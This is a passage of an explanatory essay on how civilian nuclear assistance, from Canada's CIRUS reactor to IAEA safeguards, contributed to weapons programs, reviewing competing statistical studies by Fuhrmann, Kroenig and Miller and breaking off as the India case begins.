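# How civilian nuclear assistance fed weapons programs in India, Pakistan and Iraq, and what that implies for sharing AI

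## The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The device's plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, meaning one for civil engineering or research, though such an explosion is physically the same as a weapon test.

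CIRUS was an early example of civilian nuclear assistance, the government-approved transfer of nuclear equipment, material or know-how for a stated peaceful purpose. From the 1950s, states with nuclear technology gave such assistance to dozens of others. The policy rested on the separability assumption, the belief that a country could receive the peaceful benefits of the technology without also receiving the means to build weapons. Civilian assistance later also aided weapons programs in Pakistan and Iraq, by different routes.

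### Two bomb materials

Every nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. The two common ones are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, a survey by Friess, Kütt and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains, obtaining enough of either is the main constraint on building a bomb. This is why the argument about civilian assistance is mostly about fuel rather than warheads.

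Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain one. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors burn fuel with up to 5 percent U-235, while weapon builders usually want more than 90 percent. By convention, regulators classify uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU), but its physical properties do not change abruptly at that threshold. A country does not need a different kind of plant to reach the higher levels. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to produce HEU.

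A civilian program can also hold HEU without enriching uranium, because some research reactors use HEU as fuel. A country that imports this fuel for legitimate research therefore holds small amounts of bomb material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that states without nuclear weapons held 4 tonnes of HEU at the beginning of 2025.

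Plutonium is produced differently. It occurs in nature only in traces, but a reactor makes it whenever U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so even a power station built only to generate electricity produces it. The plutonium can't be used while it remains in the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Separating it chemically from that fuel is called reprocessing, which has a civilian purpose because plutonium can also fuel reactors. Reprocessing requires heavily shielded buildings and remote handling, but separating one element from another is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element.

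Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a country with its own uranium ore, a reactor of this type and a supply of heavy water can make plutonium without an enrichment plant. Heavy water is neither an explosive nor a nuclear fuel, so it looks like one of the more harmless things a supplier could ship.

Friess and colleagues class the plutonium in typical power-reactor fuel as weapon-usable, although it contains only 50 to 60 percent plutonium-239, while weapon-grade plutonium usually has more than 90 percent. Uranium fuel for power stations must be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, but separated plutonium needs no comparable step.

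Civilian nuclear programs have produced a stock of separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, more than twice as large as the stock in or available for weapons. IPFM puts the world total at 570 tonnes, with about 140 in or available for weapons. The civilian plutonium declared by Britain, France and Russia, plus the plutonium owned by states without nuclear weapons, comes to some 330 tonnes. Most of this civilian plutonium belongs to countries that already have nuclear weapons, and it is no sign that anyone plans to misuse it. HEU is still mostly a military material, with about 1,100 of the world's roughly 1,240 tonnes in weapons or available for them.

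The overlap also includes expertise. Running reactors takes physicists and engineers, and processing used fuel takes chemists who can work behind shielding. Suppliers trained many of these people, and a chemist who had learned to recover plutonium for fuel could use the same skills to recover it for weapons.

Specialists use the term "sensitive assistance" only for help directly related to making bomb material or a bomb, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology. Research reactors and university places usually fall outside it. The distinction is useful, but it is one of degree. Friess and colleagues judge that every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce material for weapons.

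### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous part

American officials understood the overlap before there was much of a civilian nuclear industry. In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was its physicist, and the other three members came from industry. Seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, commonly known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

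The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the scheme that nearly everyone had in mind, in which nations would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check that they kept their word. Peaceful and military development, they wrote, were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a promise not to make bombs would depend on the good faith of the government that made it. Inspection could not guarantee compliance either. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know the technology as thoroughly as the operators did, because nobody can search for a factory without understanding how it works, and the job would be too dreary to attract people that good.

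Barnard and colleagues worried more about politics than about staffing. If rival nations each ran plants that could switch to bomb-making, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a motive to cheat first. They still considered inspection a vital part of any system, but thought it could work only after some other measure had reduced the task.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed that an international authority own and run all dangerous nuclear activities, leaving the rest to nations and companies. It classed an activity as dangerous if, either as it stood or after subtle alteration, it solved one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or U-235 in suitable quality and quantity, or turning them into weapons. The dangerous list therefore included uranium mining and refining, enrichment, reactors for making plutonium and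 the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, more doubtfully and under some supervision, certain power reactors.

CIRUS would have counted as dangerous by those criteria, because it burned natural uranium and could make plutonium by the kilogram. The research reactors that the consultants called safe were low-powered and ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material mixed with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but still good for reactors. Much of the safe list depended on denaturing. The consultants conceded that a determined state could remove the denaturant, but they expected this to take a large and conspicuous effort. They estimated that if a government seized the fuel of one power reactor, two or three years might pass before it had a small number of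 weapons.

The idea of denaturing has held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Something like it survives in the 20 percent enrichment threshold for uranium, but little of it remains for plutonium, because material from power reactors is now considered usable in weapons. The consultants had partly expected this, writing that the border between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed."

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also noted that fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous plants. It estimated that each kilowatt of safe power would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor. No complete atomic program could therefore be secured against operators who wanted a bomb, though a country could have a safe part of one if somebody else ran the rest. Later governments took a much broader view of how far civilian and military technology could be separated.

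### Atoms for Peace

The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, where Soviet opposition defeated it. By the time President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the Soviet Union had tested its own bombs. He warned that knowledge of how to build them would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". His speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), proposed sharing the benefits of nuclear technology under an international agency. Governments would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles. The agency would store them under guard and allocate them to agriculture, medicine and above all electric power for "the power-starved areas of the world".

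Eisenhower kept one physical control, an agency's custody of material, but dropped international ownership of plants. Enrichment works and plutonium reactors, which the 1946 consultants had refused to leave in national hands, would now stay under national control, and countries that had none could build their own peaceful programs with outside help. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had made sharing wait for enforceable safeguards, according to the former IAEA official David Fischer (2007) in *Nuclear Safeguards*. Eisenhower no longer made sharing wait for a complete system of inspection, and he counted it a "great virtue" of his proposal that it could start without the quarrels such a system would bring.

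A serious argument for this policy was that, if the knowledge was going to spread anyway, a supplier who shared it on conditions might get more restraint than one who refused while others sold it. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author describe the policy as a grand bargain in which nations would accept oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for access. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that the initiative also served to legitimize nuclear development despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the military uses of nuclear technology.

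The new agency never took custody of nuclear material. Fischer, who had helped draft its statute, listed thirty years later in *Looking back* the four tasks that Eisenhower had intended for it: drawing down the superpowers' stockpiles, distributing the material, safeguarding it, and acting as a clearing-house for nuclear information. By 1957 none of these was in prospect. The disarmament mechanism was clearly not going to work. Competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and there was a glut of nuclear material, so an agency store would have had few customers. Participants at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses had already disclosed almost every secret of nuclear technology.

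Sharing therefore went ahead without either of the physical controls its designers had proposed. Suppliers relied instead on written promises and, later, on inspectors.

### From promises to inspections

Nuclear suppliers first asked recipients for a peaceful-use assurance, a written promise to use what they received only for peaceful purposes. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. These added safeguards, meaning accounting, inspection and surveillance to detect the diversion of material or equipment from its declared peaceful use to a weapons program. American officials did the checking at first. Some other transfers in those years went ahead, according to Fischer, "under no safeguards at all." One was the CIRUS reactor. Canada agreed to supply it to India before any international inspectorate existed, and relied on India's promise to use it peacefully.

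The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. A single article of its statute required it both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not further any military purpose. The statute gave inspectors broad powers, including access at all times to all relevant places, data and people. It also let the agency require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it, a remnant of the custody idea. But these powers applied only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties asked for them.

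The IAEA's early safeguards were weaker in practice than its statute allowed. When the agency's board considered its first safeguards agreement in January 1959, for one small Japanese reactor, several members fought it. Soviet delegates likened safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, and India and its supporters distrusted foreign controls on young nuclear programs. The first general rules, in 1961, required inspectors to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit and let the host government choose their port of entry and route. The Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963, probably in part because it was worried about West Germany. By 1968, according to Fischer, the agency had rules for almost every type of nuclear plant.

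Under these rules, inspectors could track only the reactor or fuel that a supplier had provided and any plutonium that came from it, not the country's other activities. The drafters acknowledged the overlap with weapons work in the opening paragraph of their 1965 text, which describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

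The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended safeguards from individual items to whole countries. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" (*Treaty On The Non Proliferation Of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). In exchange, the members recognized one another's right to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to share the technology, and the five states that already had weapons promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Suppliers also agreed to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards covered the material involved.

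West Germany, Japan and others insisted during the negotiations that they must remain free to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and they won. The treaty therefore left these activities in national hands, under inspection, although the consultants of 1946 had thought inspection hopeless for them. The same governments also wanted to limit intrusions by foreigners who might steal industrial secrets, so routine inspections covered only the plants that a government had declared, and only agreed "strategic points" inside them. Fischer judged that these two limits "proved crucial."

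India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the safeguards they accepted applied to particular imports. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and came under full-scope safeguards.

### What inspectors can count

A supplier that wants its nuclear assistance to stay peaceful has to worry about material, equipment and knowledge, which inspectors can monitor to very different degrees.

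Nuclear material is the easiest part to monitor, because inspectors can measure the mass and isotopic make-up of plutonium and uranium. The core of the system is a kind of bookkeeping, in which a state reports what it holds and the IAEA audits the records, measures the stock, and uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has touched it between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency measures material in "significant quantities". For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained U-235, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month.

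Even here, accounting for nuclear material has weaknesses. Processing plants lose a little material in normal operation, so the accounts have to allow for small discrepancies. Inspectors also can't verify material they can't access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran at the end of July that the check on its declared highly enriched uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). At best, safeguards give warning that material may be missing, and somebody else has to act on that warning.

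Equipment is harder to safeguard. An inspector can visit a reactor and compare it with its design, and the statute allows the agency to withdraw supplied equipment if a state breaks its undertakings, though a reactor is hard to remove. But engineers who learned their trade on an imported reactor could build a second one from local parts and fuel it with local uranium. The 1965 rules covered material from facilities that a supplier had "wholly or substantially" provided, or that the state had agreed to submit, and the second reactor might well be neither. Full-scope safeguards closed that gap in law by covering the material in the second reactor too, but they worked in practice only if the government declared the reactor. Heavy water is also hard to track because it is not nuclear material. Accounts of uranium and plutonium omit it, and inspectors can follow it only where an agreement lists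 it by name.

Safeguards do almost nothing to control knowledge. The IAEA's statute includes "information" among the things that safeguards should keep from military use, but the records, reports and inspections in the 1965 rules all concern nuclear material and the plants that handle it. It is hard to see how they could cover knowledge as well, since nobody can seal what a metallurgist knows or recover it when an agreement lapses.

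Technical knowledge helps a weapons program, but how much depends on who receives it. Even discussing the 1946 plan at the United Nations would mean disclosing some technical facts. In its covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee estimated that these facts might save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb within five, but no appreciable time for a country working more slowly. The estimate was rough, and the facts covered far less than a student would learn in a few years at a foreign reactor laboratory.

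The safeguards that suppliers came to rely on were strongest for material, weaker for equipment and almost useless for skill, but civilian assistance delivered all three together. Röhrlich argues that the border between peaceful and dangerous uses did not simply come with the technology, and that governments negotiated it and settled for whatever instruments they could agree on. The history supports this, with the qualification that governments could negotiate what to inspect and permit, but no agreement could stop a uranium-fuelled reactor from making plutonium.

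The separability assumption is that when a supplier gives another state reactors, fuel, heavy water and training for peaceful purposes, the recipient's promises and safeguards will either keep that help from materially advancing a weapons program or expose the diversion early enough for others to stop it. The historical record would refute this assumption if it showed that civilian help brought a bomb substantially closer and either no one found out in time or everyone could see what was happening but no agreement forbade it.

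## Three views of whether civilian assistance spreads the bomb

To judge whether civilian assistance spread the bomb, political scientists have compared countries that received it with countries that did not, and they disagree about the result. Some find that almost any civilian help, even training scientists, raises the odds of a weapons program. Others blame only sensitive assistance. Still others think that intelligence agencies, inspectors and the threat of sanctions usually cancel whatever technical advantage a civilian program brings. A good part of the dispute arises because they define assistance differently.

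### Any help makes a bomb cheaper

In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) assembled a data set of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He defined assistance broadly, to include both reactor sales and laboratory places for visiting physicists.

Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

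Civilian assistance makes a weapons program more likely mostly by lowering its cost, because a civilian program has already paid for many of the people and much of the equipment that a weapons program needs. Suppose, as a simplification, that a government starts a weapons program when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. A hostile neighbor raises the benefit. A safe country may not want even a cheap bomb, and a threatened country with no nuclear engineers may be unable to afford one. A threatened country with a foreign-trained nuclear workforce is the most likely to start a program. The effect of assistance therefore depends on how threatened the recipient is, which statisticians call an interaction.

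Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, doubts that nuclear power stations lead to weapons, but his *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) gives a fair account of the argument that they do. It quotes the physicist John Holdren, who warned in 1983 that civilian nuclear programs could tempt governments to seek weapons "under provocation insufficient to motivate undertaking a weapons program from scratch." A civilian program could lead to weapons by making the necessary expertise cheaper. Nuclear agencies may also lobby for a bomb to enlarge their budgets or prestige, and a civilian program gives a government an innocent reason to buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If the main effect is cheaper expertise, there should be more weapons programs, and they should succeed more often. Lobbying would add programs without making them more likely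 to succeed, while a cover story would help only governments that had already decided to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann concluded that training scientists and providing research or power reactors also raised the risk, which meant suppliers could not remove the danger by withholding a few kinds of equipment. He also concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and that the United States and other major suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help. He used India and Pakistan as his case studies. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* he also sorted the agreements by type and, as Miller reports, found that those about nuclear energy were associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons.

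In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a similar question about aid from the IAEA itself, which runs technical cooperation programs for its member states alongside its inspections. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing the journal issue in which the study appeared, say it builds on the earlier work about agreements and sensitive transfers. According to Miller's summary, the study found that states that received IAEA aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The finding is uncomfortable for the agency because its statute requires it to keep its help from furthering any military purpose.

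Counting agreements is a rough way to measure help. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, Ireland and Libya, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor in the years the data cover. Random error usually weakens a correlation, so if the error here is random, finding a correlation anyway counts somewhat in Fuhrmann's favor. But a government may sign many agreements because it is already ambitious about nuclear technology, and then the count measures its ambition as well as the help it received.

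### Only sensitive assistance matters

Critics soon responded to Fuhrmann in *International Security*, the journal that had published his article. The critics in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) were Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, and Fuhrmann also contributed to the exchange. Kroenig had a particular stake in the argument because he had published a statistical study a year earlier that identified a much narrower danger.

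In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only sensitive assistance, meaning help designing and building nuclear weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. He admitted that the line between this and other help is "often fuzzy in practice" but thought most scientists would draw it in roughly the same place.

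He starts from the difficulties of building a bomb. Designs for enrichment plants and implosion weapons are not public. Even with a design, engineers learn by failing. A gas centrifuge, for example, spins large metal cylinders at about 300 meters a second, and beginners crash them. Building everything at home is expensive and takes years, which gives other governments time to object. A supplier that has already solved these problems can hand over a working design and send people who know how to run the plant.

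Israel is Kroenig's clearest example. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. From the 1960s on, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help. Both refused, and Egypt still has no bomb.

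Kroenig tested the argument on 156 countries between 1945 and 2000 with a hazard model, which estimates a country's risk of acquiring its first bomb at a given time if it has none yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is the baseline risk, each x is a factor, such as whether the country has ever received sensitive assistance (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each β is that factor's estimated weight. With controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, the weight on sensitive assistance was 2.09. Since exp(2.09) is about 8.1, a recipient had roughly eight times the risk of a similar country without such help. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, the multiple was about 4.4.

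These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. The standard error on the first implies a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 28 times. In the model, a country's own industry had a far larger effect than help from abroad. Producing steel and having more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity multiplied the risk about 31 times. Because suppliers do not hand out sensitive technology at random, Kroenig also compared recipients only with the non-recipients that most resembled them. The estimated effect of assistance then rose to nearly 13 times, with a still wider margin.

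Kroenig's most direct finding on civilian assistance is in a footnote. He reran his models to see whether foreign help in building a research or power reactor had the same effect as sensitive assistance, and found that it did not. The estimated effect was negative in every model and statistically significant in some, so countries that received this help were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working.

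This conflicts directly with Fuhrmann's result, perhaps partly because Kroenig and Fuhrmann measured assistance differently. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. A count can distinguish an occasional customer from a government that spent decades gathering nuclear technology from as many suppliers as it could.

The main estimate in Kroenig's study depends on very few countries. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons during the period he studied, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. His result remains statistically significant if he removes any one of the three, but not if he removes any two.

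Those three countries also received help that was hardly civilian. The Soviet Union supplied China partly to strengthen it against a possible American attack. Israel got its weapon design from France, and Pakistan got both a design and highly enriched uranium from China. To that extent, the estimate reflects the unsurprising effect of one government deliberately helping another build a bomb, and it is weak evidence about sales for peaceful use. Among the other recipients, Japan received French reprocessing technology in 1971 and Brazil received German enrichment and reprocessing technology in 1979, and neither has nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve recipients had none at the end of 2000, though North Korea tested a device in 2006.

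A yes-or-no measure is also coarse. Egypt, the country that suppliers turned away, is on Kroenig's list of recipients because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980. Kroenig counts a supplier as giving sensitive assistance whether it delivers only the shielded cells for a reprocessing plant or builds the whole plant.

Current policy advice often makes the same distinction as Kroenig. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet*, updated in May 2025, identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the key risk and recommends that countries buy their fuel on the international market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, some members of Congress want the United States to sell civilian technology only to countries that forgo both processes. The same publication calls the near-term threat from civil nuclear commerce,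 particularly reactor transfers, "far from clear", partly because every state except India, Israel and Pakistan belongs to the NPT.

### Outside pressure cancels the advantage

Miller grants that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes one politically harder to build, by about as much. A country that builds power stations buys regularly from foreign firms, has large sites that satellites and spies can watch, and usually has inspectors on the premises, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons program alongside it. The country also has more to lose. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others depended on suppliers who could cut them off.

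Sweden, for example, set up a nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a bomb, since generating electricity would also produce plutonium. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors burning enriched American fuel made better financial sense, though these came with American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its dependence gave the United States leverage. Miller sees similar leverage in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. He concedes that these are easy cases for his argument, since all four countries were allies or friends of the United States.

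In his statistical comparison, Miller counted a country as having an energy program if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and as pursuing weapons if it had taken an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision to build them. His main comparisons follow.

| Comparison | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
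| The same chance, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

If reactors under construction count as energy programs, countries with energy programs started weapons programs at more than twice the rate of the others. This is only weak evidence against Miller because it rests on few cases. The rates work out to four starts in 780 country-years for countries with energy programs and eleven in 5,418 for the others (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Even if reactors made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The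 gap also shrinks once the model allows for wealth and industry, because rich industrial countries can more easily build both reactors and bombs.

Miller ran nine versions of the model. The estimated effect of energy programs was negative in seven, and in none was it distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 percent level. If we ignore significance, an energy program multiplied the odds of starting a weapons program by 1.4 in the version with controls for wealth and industry, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.2.

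The history behind the numbers is perhaps more persuasive. Twenty-eight countries, including Canada, Japan and Finland, had nuclear energy programs and never pursued weapons. Only five of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons after 1954 had begun an energy program first. Of those, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars still disagree about whether it wanted a bomb.

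Even so, failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Miller acknowledges that rare events limit the power of his tests, but argues that a strong effect should still have produced large positive estimates. That seems right. With only fifteen starts in the data set, though, the tests could easily miss a moderate effect, which might matter to a supplier deciding whether to sell a reactor.

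American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons program when the country also had an energy program, but they were hardly more accurate. About 37 percent of their assessments were roughly right, against 33 percent for countries without an energy program, because overestimates mostly replaced the underestimates. The resulting alarm may be enough to bring pressure on a would-be nuclear power, as Miller's argument requires, but it also falls on some countries that are further from a bomb than analysts think. Miller notes that all sixty assessments are declassified, and governments may be slower to release the ones that embarrass them.

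Pressure also has to be severe enough to deter a government. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons while they had energy programs. The South African government used its power program to justify an enrichment plant that later made HEU for bombs. It faced sanctions from the mid-1970s, but its leaders believed that the sanctions were also a response to apartheid and would remain whatever they did about the bomb. The United States did not threaten France at all. Miller concludes from such cases that preventing energy programs from leading to weapons depends heavily on costly sanctions, which means that it depends on a supplier's willingness to impose them.

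If Miller is right, refusing to sell reactors could backfire. He cites R. Scott Kemp, who showed that a country with fairly modest skills could build gas centrifuges on its own, without a reactor and with almost nothing for outsiders to detect. A government that suppliers turn away might take that route, and the suppliers then could not see its program and would have nothing to withhold. Supporters of American nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia have made a similar argument. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance publicized a letter from nonproliferation experts who said that American conditions and controls would create barriers to any Saudi weapons ambitions.

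That advice assumes that suppliers keep their leverage. Miller records that in 2017 American vendors had won only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. A contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market* is calmer, arguing that Russia and China have their own reasons to prevent accidents and proliferation and belong to most of the same agreements. Both countries might enforce the rules, but a buyer with several possible suppliers has less to fear from any one of them.

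### Why the statistics leave the question open

These scholars contradict one another less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, fits Fuhrmann's definition of civilian assistance. Kroenig would not count it as sensitive assistance, since it was a research reactor, and his list of recipients does not include India. Miller explicitly leaves research reactors out of his definition of an energy program, which is sensible because he is studying the effects of power stations, but his result therefore can't show that supplying a reactor like CIRUS is safe.

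Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA technical aid may raise the odds of proliferation even though energy programs do not. He suggests that the restraints are weaker on small projects. Ending a research agreement does the recipient little harm, whereas losing the fuel for its power stations can cripple its economy. If so, the modest help that suppliers worry about least may be the riskiest per dollar, because it passes on skills without creating much dependence. But Kroenig reports in a footnote that the relationship is still negative when he covers research reactors as well as power reactors, and nobody has resolved the discrepancy.

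A deeper problem is that some governments seek nuclear help because they already want a bomb, as Sweden did. A researcher may then conclude that civilian assistance caused a weapons program when an earlier decision caused both. The order of events is often the reverse of what the temptation argument requires. Miller found that construction of power reactors began after the weapons program had started in France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. He tried to limit the problem by comparing each year's reactors with the following year's decisions about weapons, but a one-year gap is short when a government may think about a bomb for a decade before acting.

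Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion article, Fuhrmann found that governments give civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, to court their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, likewise traced sensitive transfers to strategy rather than profit, and found that a shared enemy was one of the conditions that made them more likely. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want a bomb with or without help. Statistical controls for rivalries and alliances address part of this problem, as does comparing recipients with similar non-recipients, but neither method can measure a government's private intentions.

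Recipients that already want weapons probably make assistance look more dangerous than it is. Cautious suppliers would make it look safer than it is if they refused reactors to the most worrying governments and sold only to the rest. Miller looked for this and found little sign of it. The United States and others tried to keep power reactors out of Libya and Iran but succeeded only in Libya, and both countries had already begun weapons programs. He is less able to rule out that countries which build power stations want bombs less, for reasons nobody has measured.

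With so few events, the classification of one country can change a result. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy program, although it briefly had a power reactor under construction as part of a deal meant to freeze its plutonium program. Counting it as having one raises the success rate of weapons programs in countries with energy programs to 50 percent, against 28.5 percent for the rest. Other scholars' lists of weapons programs show no consistent advantage for either group. Removing Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, erases the near-significant gap in how often countries with and without energy programs start weapons programs. By the time Miller wrote, researchers had reported more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, several times the number of countries that have ever built a bomb.

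Measures of technical ability have been unreliable too. According to McKinney's *Reactive Latency* (2019), scholars long judged whether a country could build a bomb by stand-ins such as its steel output, or whether its factories assembled cars or televisions. One widely used index rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001. A 2015 data set improved on this by recording actual enrichment and reprocessing facilities. By McKinney's count, thirty-one states have had such capabilities, but only nine developed weapons.

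Most statistical studies count a country that stops just short of a bomb as a country without one. Miller counts twenty-one countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing without acquiring weapons, fifteen of which had energy programs. He regards this as an imperfect but tolerable outcome, because a country without a weapon cannot start a nuclear war. The outcome is less comfortable for a supplier that promised its voters purely peaceful use. A recipient may gain bargaining power just from being able to build a bomb quickly.

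### What the case histories can add

Averages over thousands of country-years cannot show why a particular government misused a particular reactor, or whether anyone could have stopped it. The histories of India, Pakistan and Iraq can at least narrow three disputes that the statistics do not settle.

One question is whether better terms would have prevented misuse. If Miller is right, a clear prohibition backed by a painful threat should often work, and the failures should come from vague contracts or from suppliers who had other priorities. Fuhrmann's argument is less encouraging, because even a perfectly drafted contract leaves the recipient with trained people and makes its next attempt cheaper. The relevant evidence is the wording of the promise, what the supplier could still withhold when trouble came, and whether the recipient would have accepted stricter terms. If it would have gone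 to a laxer supplier instead, stricter terms would not have prevented the misuse.

Another question is whether anyone can contain know-how. Fuhrmann counts training scientists among the kinds of help that raise the risk. Alexander Montgomery, whose objection Kroenig reports, argues that recipients still struggle without tacit knowledge, which comes from long experience of making weapons and not from manuals. Kroenig replies in effect that suppliers can transfer this knowledge too, by sending people. Both could be right about different skills. Running a research reactor takes different skills from making a centrifuge spin without breaking, so it matters which people moved from civilian to military work and what they had learned abroad.

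The remaining dispute is whether inspection works in time to stop a weapons program. Kroenig writes that by the time American intelligence agencies grasped the extent of Israel's program, Washington had few ways left to stop it. Miller describes a slower failure in North Korea, which had no power program to draw attention. American intelligence spotted a new reactor there in 1982, two years after construction began, but did not realize until 1984 that it was large enough to suit plutonium production. International action followed in 1992. By then, according to IAEA analysis, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

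## India: plutonium from a reactor given for peaceful use

India promised Canada and the United States that the CIRUS reactor would serve peaceful purposes, then used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion. People still disagree about whether India broke the promise or did something it allowed, because the suppliers had not written down what "peaceful" meant. The suppliers needed inspectors and penalties to enforce a clear promise, but if the promise was vague, they first needed to define which uses it allowed.

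### A reactor supplied as foreign aid

Canada and India signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956. The reactor was part of Canada's contribution to the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid program for Asia. According to a summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation. It would also train Indian staff and send experts for the construction and first operation. India would provide the site, local labor and materials, and would use the reactor for peaceful purposes only.

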